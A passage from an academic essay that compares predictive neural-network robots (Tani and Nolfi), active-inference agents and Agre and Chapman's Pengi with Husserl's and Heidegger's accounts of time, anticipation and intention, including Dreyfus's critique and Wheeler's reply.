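In a run of about 2,100 steps, the robot made five room visits. On the first visit to Room A, one lower module won along straight walls and another won at both left turns and T-junctions. In Room B, a third module won at right turns. By the time the robot was going round Room A again, a fourth module had taken over the T-junctions. The division stayed much the same for the rest of the run, with four movement units (straight wall, left turn, right turn and T-junction) and one module left over.

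After about 800 steps, the higher level settled into a stable pattern in which one module won in Room A and another in Room B. A different module had won during the first visit to Room A, but it stopped winning there once the lower-level movement units had changed. When the robot left Room B for Room A at around step 1,770, the winning module changed within a few higher-level steps.

Tani and Nolfi ran the experiment five times, varying the robot's starting position and the network's initial connections. The higher level separated the two rooms in four of the five runs. In three of those four, the lower level formed the same movement units, and in the fourth it divided the movements differently. In the run that failed, the lower level never stopped changing, so the higher level had nothing stable to learn from.

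Tani and Nolfi's evidence supports the conclusion that each higher module had learned to predict a repeating series of movements. This is a narrower result than they describe when they say the higher level created the concept of a room. The robot always circled in the same direction, and because the simulation contained no noise, every circuit of a room followed the same path. The experiment does not test whether the module for Room A would still have won if the robot had gone round the other way.

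Tani explains why different modules learned the two rooms. Within a room, a module could learn to predict each movement from the ones before. The door opened only after every third circuit, which was too rare for the modules to learn. If it had opened on every circuit, he expects that one module would have learned both rooms as a single long series. On this explanation, the network divides its stream where prediction fails, and a wall or a door matters only if it causes such a failure.

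### A path the network did not choose

A built-in controller steered the robot towards open space and away from obstacles. It worked independently of the network, so deleting the network would not have changed the robot's path.

The network therefore anticipates only in a limited sense. Its predictions affect which module wins and what the modules learn, but not where the robot goes. When the robot left Room B, the Room B module's predictions failed and another module took over. The network could not keep the robot in Room B, and doing so would not have benefited it. When its predictions fail, the network can only revise them, just as the detective in Anscombe's shopping example can only correct his list.

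Tani and Nolfi acknowledged this limit and proposed having the robot learn actions and adding signals from the higher level to the lower, so that it could pursue goals. In 1996 Tani had already used a similar network to make plans for a real mobile robot, but the designer had fixed in advance where the stream would divide.

### Context, prediction and the edge of the "now"

Tani matches three features of the network to Husserl's account. The context loop corresponds to retention, since it carries the recent past into the present step. The module's prediction corresponds to protention. The third match, Tani's own addition, concerns where the "now" ends and how something a person has only just lived through becomes an event she can later recall. He proposes that the now ends where prediction fails. As long as the stream matches what the winning module predicts, everything belongs to one stretch.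 When prediction fails and another module wins, the stretch before the break becomes a finished unit, which the higher level can take up as one item in a series.

The gates take time to settle on a winner, so the network does not immediately classify what has just happened. Tani suggests that this delay is why people experience the immediate past first as an impression, and only afterwards as an event they can recall. When he tries to remember turning on the television, he recalls sitting down on the couch, picking up the remote control and pressing the button, but he does not replay the whole movement. He thinks people get their sense of an ordered past, which Husserl called objective time, by rebuilding experience from such units, and that they lose some detail in the process.

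The context values partly match retention, since they work automatically, fade, and are not a separate recollection. But Husserl required retention to do more than let the past affect the present. A listener retains the earlier note *as* earlier, and nothing in the experiment shows that the two context values present anything as past. Tani describes retention as a lingering impression of the earlier note, which sounds more like the echo that Husserl contrasted with retention. Tani's program also uses a stored window of past readings to determine where to divide the stream, and Husserl thought a stored record could not explain awareness of the past.

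Protention fits less well, because a module's prediction is a separate output. Normally the sensors supply the next input whatever the module predicted, so the prediction affects the module's next state only if the researchers disconnect the sensors and feed the outputs back in. They did this with the higher modules after training. The two that had specialised in rooms kept producing repeating patterns, while the other three settled into a fixed state.

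The proposal that a failed prediction marks the edge of the now has a different problem. A pianist's wrong note sounds wrong because the listener still retains the phrase that led up to it. If the surprise had closed off the earlier notes, she would have nothing to compare the new one with, so a failed prediction cannot mark the end of retention. The weaker claim that it marks the end of an *event*, as a person later divides up what she heard, is plausible. This claim also accounts for Tani's observation about levels. Someone who hears an unfamiliar phrase after a familiar one will say that *now* she hears a strange phrase, but if one note in the phrase is a slip, she will say that now she hears a strange note. In the model, the break occurs at the higher level in the first case and at the lower level in the second. Tani supports the claim with such examples from ordinary listening, not with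 measurements of listeners.

### Other networks and Grush's objection

The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for Husserl's structure in a neural network before Tani did. His 1995 conference paper *Wooden Iron?* discusses Lexin, a network that Sven Anderson and Robert Port built to recognise short patterns of sound. The activity of all its units at one moment can be pictured as a point in a space of possible states. Each sound pushes the point towards a particular location, so a series of sounds sends it along a winding path. The network recognises a familiar pattern when the path enters a region that only that pattern's sounds, with the right timing, can reach.

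For van Gelder, retention is the location of this point, considered as the result of the sounds so far. Protention is the same location, considered as what determines where the point will go next if nothing disturbs it. He checks this account against a list of properties that Husserl gave to retention and finds that nearly all of them fit. The location exists in the present, depends on the order of the earlier sounds, and is influenced less by older sounds as time passes. Husserl's claim that people in some sense *perceive* the past does not fit. Husserl admitted that a "perceived past" sounded like a contradiction, as "wooden iron" does, and van Gelder concludes that he should have dropped the idea.

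He also uses Husserl to criticise a rival kind of program that stores a whole sound pattern in a buffer and analyses it afterwards. People hear a tune as a tune while it is still playing, so he thinks a system that has to wait for the end is a poor model of how they hear. Tani's program also has a buffer, but it updates its modules at each step, so most of this criticism doesn't apply to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science* reports that the philosopher Dan Lloyd found van Gelder's account incomplete. Lloyd objected that Husserl sets aside the actual past along with the rest of the objective world, so showing that a system's real history has influenced its present state is not enough to show retention. Retention has to be the presence now of an *apparent* past, and it has to include the whole of the previous moment, not just some aspect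 of it.

Lloyd therefore used a network whose context units copy the complete state of its inner layer at every step. He trained it on beeps that came at random, each followed by a "boop" after a fixed delay, and it learned to predict the boops. He then trained a second network to read the first one's inner layer. From that layer alone, the second network could recover the current input, the next output and, less accurately, the layer's previous state. Lloyd compared these three to primal impression, protention and retention, without claiming that the network was conscious. The result shows that the inner layer contains information about the past, but the network that reads it is a separate system that Lloyd trained for the purpose, much like the inner observer that Husserl wanted to do without.

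The philosopher Rick Grush objects that these accounts mistake features of the mechanism for features of the experience. A brain state may bear traces of what happened a second ago, but the experience it produces need not include an awareness of that event, just as an experience of red need not involve anything red in the brain. Grush adds that if van Gelder's analysis were right, "every physical system in the universe would exhibit Husserlian retention". For example, the position and speed of a ball rolling across a table result from earlier pushes and determine where it will go next. The objection also applies to Tani, because he too matches a process in the network to an experience on the basis of a roughly similar structure in time.

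In Grush's own model, the brain represents a short stretch of time at each moment, perhaps a tenth of a second in either direction, and revises it as new information arrives. This would explain an illusion in which a person receives several taps at the wrist, several midway up the arm and several at the elbow, but feels evenly spaced taps travelling up the arm. In the model, the brain revises its estimate of where the earlier taps fell once the later ones arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this model leaves the same gap, because a brain could contain a record that covers a stretch of time while the experience itself is spread out over that time, as extensional theories hold.

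Van Gelder can reply that the ball is not recognising anything. He identifies retention with the location of a system that is in the process of recognising a pattern, which excludes the ball and most other physical systems. He also compares his proposal with the discovery of genes, where the theory of heredity specified what a gene had to do and molecular biologists found what did it. This comparison is weaker than it looks. Once biologists had found something that did everything a gene had to do, nothing was left to explain. But Husserl was describing an experience, and Grush's objection leaves open whether a system could do the recognising without any experience.

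One could reply more modestly by dropping the claim about experience. Tani says only that his model might explain how objective time arises *if* the human brain works on similar principles. On this reading, the model is a hypothesis about how people, who already have experiences, come to divide them into events. Grush's objection does not refute that hypothesis, and psychologists could test it by checking whether people remember a boundary where their predictions failed. The hypothesis could be true even if the robot experiences nothing. This seems the best way to interpret the two-room experiment, but the experiment then provides no evidence that the robot has a "now" of its own.

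### A self that appears when anticipation fails

Tani (2009), in *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, goes beyond that modest reading and argues that a self shows itself when anticipation fails. He bases the claim on a different robot, a real one with a camera, which travelled round a space with five landmarks (two coloured objects and three corners) while a network learned to predict which landmark would come next and where. The smaller the recent prediction errors, the more the predictions influenced what the robot recognised and the less time it spent looking.

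In three trials of about 21 circuits each, the robot alternated between smooth periods and periods of failure, although its surroundings never changed. Tani argues that success made the system rigid. As errors fell, the robot looked at each landmark for less time and matched it against a narrower expected image, until a slight drift in its path could make it miss one. Errors then rose, the robot looked for longer, and its path wandered more.

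Tani compares this with Heidegger's example of a carpenter, who notices neither himself nor his hammer until something goes wrong with the hammering. Tani writes that nothing separates the robot's mind from the world while its predictions hold. When they fail, the robot's attention turns to the conflict, and its "self-consciousness" arises.

In the trials, the system alternates between success and failure without any outside cause. Tani interprets this as the robot becoming aware of itself, but the comparison with the carpenter gives that interpretation limited support. A broken hammer matters to the carpenter because he has something to build, while a missed landmark interrupts only the robot's predicting and its tour of the room. Tani's claim also conflicts with Zahavi's reading of Husserl, in which a breakdown may lead someone absorbed in her work to reflect on herself but does not create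 her self-awareness.

White and Tani (2017), in *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure Essential to Consciousness*, defend the stronger view. They distinguish simulated consciousness, which only resembles consciousness from the outside, from *formal consciousness*, which they attribute to Tani's robots. They argue that consciousness arises in an agent's effort to restore the match between what it anticipates and what it encounters, so a robot that reproduces this cycle of breakdown and recovery reproduces the structure that matters. The argument assumes this theory of consciousness, which the robots cannot confirm. White and Tani also deny that humanlike conversation or self-report can guarantee consciousness, so it is unclear what a robot could do that would count against their view.

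They also find signs of free will in a robot that had learned several sequences of movement. When Tani took hold of its hands to correct an unexpected movement, it moved in yet another way. In an earlier experiment, five people each spent up to an hour trying to discover which arm movements a humanoid robot had learned to imitate. Most said it occasionally seemed to have a will of its own, typically in the middle of the session, when they could predict it only some of the time. This is evidence about when people attribute a will to something, but unpredictability is a poor sign of intention. The baker's intention makes her more predictable, and her friends rely on this when they come to lunch without bringing bread.

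Some of the later networks do control the robot's movements. In *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, Yamashita and Tani (2008) replaced separate modules with a single network in which some units change quickly and others slowly. It controlled a humanoid robot and combined learned movements into new sequences. Tani's 2009 paper describes another experiment, in which a network drove a robot arm. If an object stood in the centre of the table, the arm was to reach for it and return, over and over. If the object stood on the left, the arm was to move to the centre, trace a C shape and return.

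When the experimenter moved the object from the centre to the left partway through, the arm's movements became erratic, and the network's forecast of its own next movements switched back and forth between the two tasks. Its estimate of what it had just been doing also fluctuated. In one run the network took about 20 steps to settle into the second task. Over five runs the transition lasted from 10 steps to more than 30, and once the arm knocked the object off the table.

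This network's predictions guide the arm, so a failed prediction changes both what the robot predicts and what it does. But the experimenter had taught the robot which routine went with each position of the object, and it switched routines when the position changed. A baker who finds the flour bag empty goes out for more because she is still making bread. The robot had no continuing aim of this kind to give it a reason to go after the object in its new place.

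## Agents that choose actions by predicting their own observations

Tani's robot learned to predict its path through two rooms, but a separate controller chose that path. In *active inference*, an approach to modelling brains and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, an agent also uses its predictions to select actions. It predicts what it would observe under each available course of action and favours those that lead to observations it prefers. Several researchers have used such agents to model Husserl's account of time. But active inference expresses preferences in the same mathematical form as predictions, which makes wanting something look like a way of expecting it.

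### How the model works

Suppose an agent faces two closed doors, with food behind one. The food's location is a *hidden state*, because the agent can only infer it. What the agent sees when it opens a door is an *observation*. The agent's *generative model* is a set of probabilities that link hidden states to observations and describe how the states change. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution in this model.

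Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, list the model's parts by letter. A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and B gives the probability of moving from one state to another. D holds the starting beliefs, here 0.5 for each door. C holds the preferences, written as probabilities of observations: 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food. (E holds habits, which play no part in this example.)

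After each observation, the agent revises its beliefs by lowering its *variational free energy*, a quantity that falls as the beliefs approach those given by Bayes' rule. In a case this small, the agent can apply the rule exactly. If a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time points to the left door, the agent's belief that the food is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

To choose what to do, the agent scores each *policy*, or possible course of action, by its *expected free energy*, G. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, give a formula that, for an agent that already knows how its world works, comes to this:

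G(u) = −E[D(Q(s | o, u) ‖ Q(s | u))] − E[ln P(o | c)]

Here u is the policy, s the hidden state and o the observation. Q is the agent's beliefs and forecasts, P(o | c) its preferences, and E an average over the observations it forecasts. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first average is therefore the *expected information gain*, or how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The second is the *expected log preference*, which is higher when the agent is likely to observe what it prefers. Both have minus signs, so a low G means that the agent expects the policy to bring information, preferred observations, or both. The full formula adds a term for what the agent would learn about the model itself, such as how reliable the cue is.

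The agent then uses softmax, the function that set the modules' shares in Tani and Nolfi's program, to turn the scores into a probability for each policy: P(u) = σ(−γG(u)). The larger γ is, the more strongly the agent favours the best policy.

### Two doors and a cue

If the agent opens a door at once, it finds food half the time, so its expected log preference is 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1, or about −1.20. If it first consults the cue and then opens the door the cue indicates, it finds food nine times in ten, and the figure rises to 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33. The cue yields about 0.37 nats of information. (A nat is a unit like the bit, and learning the result of a fair coin toss yields 0.69 nats.)

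The agent gains 0.69 nats in total whether it opens a door at once or consults the cue first, because seeing what is behind one door settles where the food is. An agent that consults the cue first gets 0.37 of those nats from the cue and the rest from the door. If consulting the cue carries no penalty, G is about 0.51 for opening a door at once and −0.37 for consulting the cue first. The whole difference comes from the better chance of food, not from extra information. With γ at 1, the agent consults the cue about 71 per cent of the time, and with γ at 4, about 97 per cent.

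The advantage appears only if the agent looks two steps ahead, because the cue on its own gives less information than a door. The agent also needs a conditional plan to open whichever door the cue indicates, which a fixed list of actions cannot express. Albarracin and colleagues describe a "sophisticated" version of active inference that can express such a plan. It searches a tree of possible actions and observations, and follows only the more probable branches.

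The example also lets us test whether a step depends on the larger act. If the programmer changes the preference for food to 0.5, both policies score the same, so the agent no longer favours consulting the cue. If she changes it to 0.1, the agent consults the cue and then opens the other door. So consulting the cue is a step towards food in roughly the way that the baker's reach for the flour is a step towards a loaf.

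### Husserl's terms in the model

Albarracin and colleagues call their mapping a "first sketch". The right-hand column below applies it to the doors.

| Husserl's term | Part of the model | In the door example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyletic data: raw sensory material that limits what a person can experience but is not itself experienced | Observations | The cue's signal |
| Perceptual experience | Hidden states, as the agent infers them | "The food is probably on the left" |
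| Sedimented knowledge: the background understanding that past experience leaves behind | A and B | How reliable the cue is |
| Retention | The earlier beliefs from which B predicts the present | The belief held before the cue |
| Protention | The prediction that the agent compares with its current observation, or B's estimate of the next state | The forecast of what is behind the door |
| Fulfilment and frustration | How much free energy the new observation produces | Little if the food is where the agent expected it |
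| Horizon | All the continuations that would not surprise the agent | The ways the search could normally go |
| Recollection and deliberate expectation | States that a higher level of the model represents explicitly | A belief about yesterday's search |
| Values | C | 0.9 for food |

The agent's comparison of a predicted observation with the one it is receiving need not involve the future. *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation* (Brette, 2026) criticises a related theory of the brain, in which "prediction neurons" cancel incoming sensory signals. Its example of real anticipation is a photosynthetic bacterium whose chromosome loosens shortly before dawn, in time for the cell to express the genes it will need. B's estimate of the next state also concerns the future, so it is a better candidate for protention than the comparison.

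The most convincing match is with Husserl's concept of horizon. Someone looking at an oak tree is ready to find more or fewer branches on the far side, but not a sign nailed to the trunk. Husserl tied such expectations to the perceiver's ability to walk around the tree, and the agent's predictions likewise depend on what it might do next.

The correspondence between the middle column and the left-hand one is an interpretation of the mathematics. No equation shows that an inferred hidden state is a perceptual experience. The agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to "food on the left", but this does not settle whether anything appears to it at all. Albarracin and colleagues put "experience" in quotation marks when they apply it to agents, and leave open whether such models describe real processes or are only useful for modelling experience. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) reports a similar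 criticism of the *free energy principle*, the broader theory behind active inference. According to this criticism, the principle is a mathematical framework for building models and not an empirical theory. If that is right, being able to write Husserl's description in this form is weak evidence about which systems have experiences.

### Two kinds of time in one equation

Bogotá and Djebbara (2023), in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology*, examine how the model handles time. They set two conditions for a model of experienced time. Its present moment must include the just-past and the about-to-come, and it must combine experienced time with the objective order of events. They argue that active inference meets both, on the strength of the rule by which the agent updates its beliefs:

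s(τ) = σ(ln B s(τ−1) + ln B · s(τ+1) + ln A · o(τ))

The agent's belief about a moment τ combines its beliefs about the moments before and after with what it observes. The agent can also hold different beliefs about the same moment at different times. If it opens the left door and finds nothing, it can revise its belief about where the food was when it consulted the cue. Bogotá and Djebbara track these changes by giving each belief two time labels, one for experienced time and one for objective time. They call the resulting structure "integrated continuity".

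Past and future terms both enter the equation for the present belief, but their phenomenological labels are less secure. Bogotá and Djebbara call the forward term protention because it is what the previous moment anticipated. They call the backward term primal impression and the observation term retention. Albarracin and colleagues treat observations as the raw material of the present, so the observation term stands for the present in their paper and for the past in Bogotá and Djebbara's. To make the labels fit, Bogotá and Djebbara also move the observation's time index back by one step. Their own equation for the present moment starts from a joint probability with four factors and then drops one, the probability of the present given the other three. That equation is better read as a proposal about how past and future combine than as a derivation.

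Bogotá and Djebbara acknowledge that their analysis leaves out policies, and that without action the model reduces to a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for inferring a sequence of unseen states. Engineers have long used such models to recognise speech, so a dictation program might meet both conditions. Grush objected that van Gelder's account implies retention in every physical system, and a milder form of that objection applies here. People's visual judgements are biased towards what they have just seen, and Bogotá and Djebbara predict from their analysis that the other senses have the same bias, which psychologists could test. Finding it would show that the past influences present perception in those senses too, but it would not show that their labels are right.

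### Anticipating together

For Husserl, protention belongs to one person's stream of experience. In *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024) extend the concept to groups, whose members often anticipate the same things without saying so. On this proposal, the members share the content of their anticipations but not a single stream of experience.

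The formal part uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. A *polynomial functor* lists the configurations an agent can adopt and the inputs it could receive in each one. An agent with its eyes closed, for example, cannot receive an image. Further constructions let each agent predict what the others will do and how the environment will respond to all of them. These constructions don't make the agents' predictions agree, so Albarracin and colleagues add *sheaves*, which combine local pieces of information that match wherever they overlap. Suppose a building has two rooms joined by a corridor, and two agents each have a model of the corridor and a different room. If their models agree about the corridor, they combine into one model of the building. Agents whose models combine in this way may count as sharing protentions, if the models are suitable.

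Functors and sheaves are well-established mathematics, but their use here is a proposal that no simulation yet supports. In the published reviews of *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, one referee pointed out that the paper contained no empirical evidence. Another asked why it singled out protention, when a group's behaviour also depends on predictions that its members do not share, and why it needed category theory at all. The authors replied that the paper was a first step and did not yet provide a testable model. The choice of formalism is also unsettled, since *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) uses other category-theoretic constructions for the same three aspects of time.

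Agents can share protentions without sharing a goal, which is a further problem for the paper's attempt to explain shared goals through shared protentions. Two chess players may agree about the position and correctly anticipate each other's next moves while each tries to beat the other. Fitting their models of the world together would not give them a common aim. *Interactive inference* (2022) addresses this more directly by modelling two agents that act together as leader and follower. The leader's model includes beliefs about the goal of their shared task, so uncertainty about that goal affects how the leader scores its policies. The leader therefore favours actions that make the goal clearer to the follower, without any added reward for being helpful.

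### Wanting and expecting

The preference of 0.9 for food makes little sense as a forecast, because the agent's forecast of food is 0.5 if it opens a door at once, and it has no evidence for a higher figure. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) derives such a number by using softmax to turn the value of an outcome into a prior belief that it will occur. If food is worth 2.2 and no food is worth 0, softmax gives 0.9 and 0.1. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) likewise equates an outcome's value with the logarithm of its prior probability. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) describes goals as outcomes that we "expect (hope)" to reach, although people often hope for things they do not expect.

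Suppose the cue points left, the right-hand door swings open, and there is no food behind it. The agent had predicted this observation with a probability of 0.9, so its surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability) is only 0.11 nats relative to the forecast. Under the agent's preferences, the same observation has a probability of 0.1 and a surprise of 2.30 nats. In Husserl's terms, the observation fulfils a protention, but it is not what the agent prefers. Two papers obscure this distinction between predicted and preferred observations, although it is part of the model. *Conscious active inference I* (2025) uses "surprise" for both unexpected and undesirable outcomes. Albarracin and colleagues' 2024 paper pairs the preference matrix with fulfilment and frustration, where the earlier mapping had paired it with values.

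Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that this literature contains two different theories. In the "optimistic" theory, the agent has only predictions, some of them so firm that evidence does not change them. Critics had asked why such an agent would ever leave a dark room, where nothing surprises it. The optimistic answer is that it keeps predicting a full stomach and has to leave and eat to make the prediction true. In the other theory, used in the door example, preferences have their own matrix. An agent that prefers to see red may explore, find only blue, and come to expect blue everywhere, but still prefer red. Its forecasts work like the detective's list in Anscombe's shopping example, and its preferences work like the shopper's list.

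The optimistic theory does not easily explain Bratman's video-game player, who aims at a target he doubts he will hit. If aiming were just firmly predicting a hit, he could hardly doubt that he would hit it. Learning is also hard to explain. The philosopher Colin Klein, whose objection Junker and colleagues develop, points out that a prediction must resist evidence to drive action. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated has to give up the prediction that she will drink it when thirsty.

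A separate matrix avoids these problems only if the agent does not learn its preferences the way it learns facts. Junker and colleagues discuss 2021 simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues in which agents came to prefer whatever they observed most often, so that their preferences became a kind of expectation. Where obstacles were more common than the goal, the agents learned to seek out obstacles.

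Defenders of the single-construct view accept that conclusion but argue that it is harmless. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, hold that a goal is a prediction that has acquired high *precision*, meaning the weight it is given against conflicting evidence. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. These predictions have no fixed ranking, which is meant to explain how someone can go on hunger strike. Junker and colleagues reply that the theory still has to explain what adjusts precision to suit the occasion, without assuming an inner agent that does so at will.

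More recent defences give desire a more definite role. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary, and defines desire as an inference from the agent's general emotional state to the weight each policy gets. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) treats predictions as representations that both describe and direct, so that consciously predicting one's next thought is already thinking it. The baker's "I'm baking bread" arguably does both as well. But when she doubts that the dough will rise, what she expects no longer matches what she aims to do, and a theory needs to represent both. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) argues that some states have to track what is probable and others what is valuable to the agent. The door agent meets this requirement, regardless of what its designers call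 C.

### From preference to intention

So active inference can preserve the difference between protention and wanting. But intention also requires settling on one thing, as the baker did when she turned down the trip to the coast. Friston and colleagues try to supply this commitment with a prior belief about a final hidden state, which they call an intended state. The program works backward from that state, marking every state that could reach it in one move, then every state that could reach those in one move, and so on to the present. It then heavily penalizes any next move that leads off the path.

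They tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves balls between three towers to reach a target arrangement. Both simulated agents looked only one move ahead. The agent with a preference for the target observation failed whenever a problem needed five or more moves, while the agent with an intended state solved all 100 problems. In a hard version of the video game Pong, an agent without intended states managed rallies of at most four hits, while an agent with them played fluently after about three minutes of simulated time.

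These results show that working back from a definite end is an efficient way to reach it. Route-planning software can also work back from a destination. Friston and colleagues define this behaviour as "intentional", and under their definition a baby cannot act intentionally because it lacks a precise enough model of hidden states. They call an agent "sentient" if it plans using the sensory consequences of its actions, and leave open whether their approach could account for experience.

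The search resembles the filter on options in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, but in that design the agent adopts its own plans and can reconsider them. In the simulations, the researchers supplied the intended state, and the agents had no procedure for deciding whether to keep it. Junker and colleagues doubt that a prior belief about hidden states differs enough from beliefs and desires to function as an intention. They also consider identifying intentions with the policies an agent selects, which would reduce intentions to combinations of belief and desire.

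If the cue is removed from the door example, the two doors score the same, so softmax gives each a probability of one half and the program draws one at random. If the program then rescores the policies at the next step, having drawn the left door does not itself affect the new scores. Only a change in the agent's position or beliefs could favour continuing towards that door. A person who has decided on the left door, by contrast, can treat the question as settled and start working out how to open it.

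## Pengi and the Heideggerian criticism of artificial intelligence

The door agent rescores its options at every step and never settles on a door. In the 1980s, Agre and Chapman, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that people get through most of the day in much the same way. Most researchers in artificial intelligence then thought that action consisted of making a plan and carrying it out. In *Pengi* (1987), Agre and Chapman held that people continually decide what to do now, and that these decisions precede and underlie any planning. Their program Pengi, which plays a video game, was meant to show that behaviour can look planned when there is no plan.

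### Playing without a plan

In Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a screen full of ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, while the penguin can kill bees only by kicking cubes. The bees tend to head for the penguin, but they change direction at random every few seconds. Agre (1988) points out in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* that a player who rigidly follows a plan is therefore likely to lose.

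A conventional program of the time would have given every object a name, such as BEE-34, and kept a model of the whole board up to date. Pengi instead picks things out by their role in what the penguin is doing. Agre calls this *deictic representation* and labels the roles with phrases such as *the-bee-I-am-attacking*. These phrases are for the reader and do not appear in the program. If Pengi attacks one bee and then another, each fills the same role, so whatever Pengi can do about the first, it can do about the second.

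One object can also fill two roles. Agre describes sitting outside a café and putting his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down in the breeze. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the newspaper began to blow away. He had treated the mug as a paperweight and as a cup without connecting the two.

Pengi's best technique applies when no ice cube is lined up with a bee. It kicks one cube into another so that the first stops in line with the bee, then moves the penguin behind that cube and kicks it again. A planner would work out both kicks beforehand and perform them in order, but Pengi decides on each kick separately. Its visual system keeps a few markers on the screen, and one operation moves in a straight line from a marker and drops another on the first thing it meets. With such operations, Pengi can check that the path is clear and that the second cube will stop the first. After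 the first kick it looks again, and if a cube is lined up with a bee, it kicks the cube for that reason. If the bee has gone, it does something else.

The part of Pengi that chooses actions consists of logic gates and has no memory. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) nevertheless denies that the program merely reacts, because its markers keep track of a few things from one moment to the next. He also describes a simpler program, Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. Forty-five blocks allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead handles all of them with 152 gates because it ignores most of the scene. If other blocks lie on top of the one it needs, it moves them to the table without identifying them.

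Pengi does anticipate, since where a cube will slide affects whether the penguin kicks it. The first kick also depends on the larger act, because it would serve no purpose without a bee. But Pengi has nothing like the baker's commitment to Saturday's loaf. It may break off a routine for a better opportunity, and it returns only if the old routine again looks best. Its designers also did much of the looking ahead, since they foresaw the two-cube trick when they built the circuits.

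### The relevance problem

The designers had also chosen the roles, and so had decided what could matter to the penguin. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, regards deciding what matters as the hard part. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had expected a few million stored facts to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty lay in knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. One version of this difficulty is the *frame problem* of how a program determines which of its stored facts might need revising when something in the world changes.

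Minsky proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter there. But to use the description, a program must first recognise a birthday party, which requires already knowing which features of the scene matter. The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an earlier example from Dreyfus. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must take the picture to show a face. To find the face, it must separate hair and outline from shadow, which requires knowing that this kind of scene contains people. If the program needs a further rule to determine when each rule applies, it can never start.

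Listing everything that might matter doesn't help either. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey, past results and competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner. Dreyfus observes that people can see that such facts are relevant when they come across them, although nobody would have thought to list them.

His account of how people manage this comes from Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom and attends to the chalk marks on the board. If the room gets too warm, she finds herself drawn to open a window. Her experience of classrooms has changed how the room looks to her, so she doesn't need to search through facts about it.

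The regress is a strong argument against a mind made only of explicit rules. It leaves open whether a mechanism could respond to relevance in some other way, and Dreyfus accepts that the brain is such a mechanism.

### Why Pengi was not Heideggerian enough

Dreyfus spoke about Heidegger at the MIT laboratory in 1986, and he traces Pengi's approach partly to the discussion that followed. Heidegger called the way we encounter a tool while using it *readiness-to-hand*. Dreyfus had thought of this as a property of a special class of objects, and he credits Agre with seeing that it concerns what something is for in the course of an activity. For example, a person leaving a room is absorbed in going out and hardly notices the door.

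In Pengi, however, the roles and the responses to them are fixed. When a cube with a certain function is close to the penguin, a rule makes the penguin kick it. The program learns nothing, so one game cannot change what stands out in the next. Dreyfus makes a similar complaint about the robots of Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, which continually read their sensors and kept no internal model of the world. They responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. In his view, both projects avoided the frame problem by working in settings where only a few things could matter.

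Dreyfus's description of Pengi leaves out its visual operations, but Chapman had conceded the more important point in 1989, that Pengi was confined to one game, did not improve with practice and could not detect some kinds of novelty. He regarded these as limits of one program and hoped that later programs would acquire skills.

Dreyfus saw more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits learn smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs and finds food, connections in the part of its brain that handles smell grow stronger. At the next similar sniff, activity across that area settles into a pattern, the way a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. According to Freeman, the pattern reflects what the smell has come to mean to the rabbit, and learning a new smell shifts the patterns for all the others. So past experience can change what stands out to the rabbit without adding to a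 store of facts.

People find things significant because of their needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and culture. Dreyfus therefore concluded that a program would need a model of a body and motives very like ours before it could learn to act intelligently in our world, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building such a model. He was not objecting to computers as such, since Freeman had programmed his own model on a digital computer.

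### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler accepts much of this criticism but argues that researchers will not abandon an approach until someone shows them a machine that does better. He divides the frame problem into the problems of acting appropriately within a context and moving between contexts that nobody can list in advance.

His example of action within a context is Barbara Webb's robotic model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by sound. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves towards that side. Two nerve cells pass the signal on, and their activity dies away at a rate matched to the rhythm of the male's song, so other sounds don't steer her and she never has to work out whether a sound is relevant.

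Wheeler thinks some internal representations can work in the same way. A robot built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions to avoid, and uses the map to choose its next heading. Dreyfus had argued that any program with representations must work out which of them are relevant. This robot doesn't face that problem, because its map has only one use.

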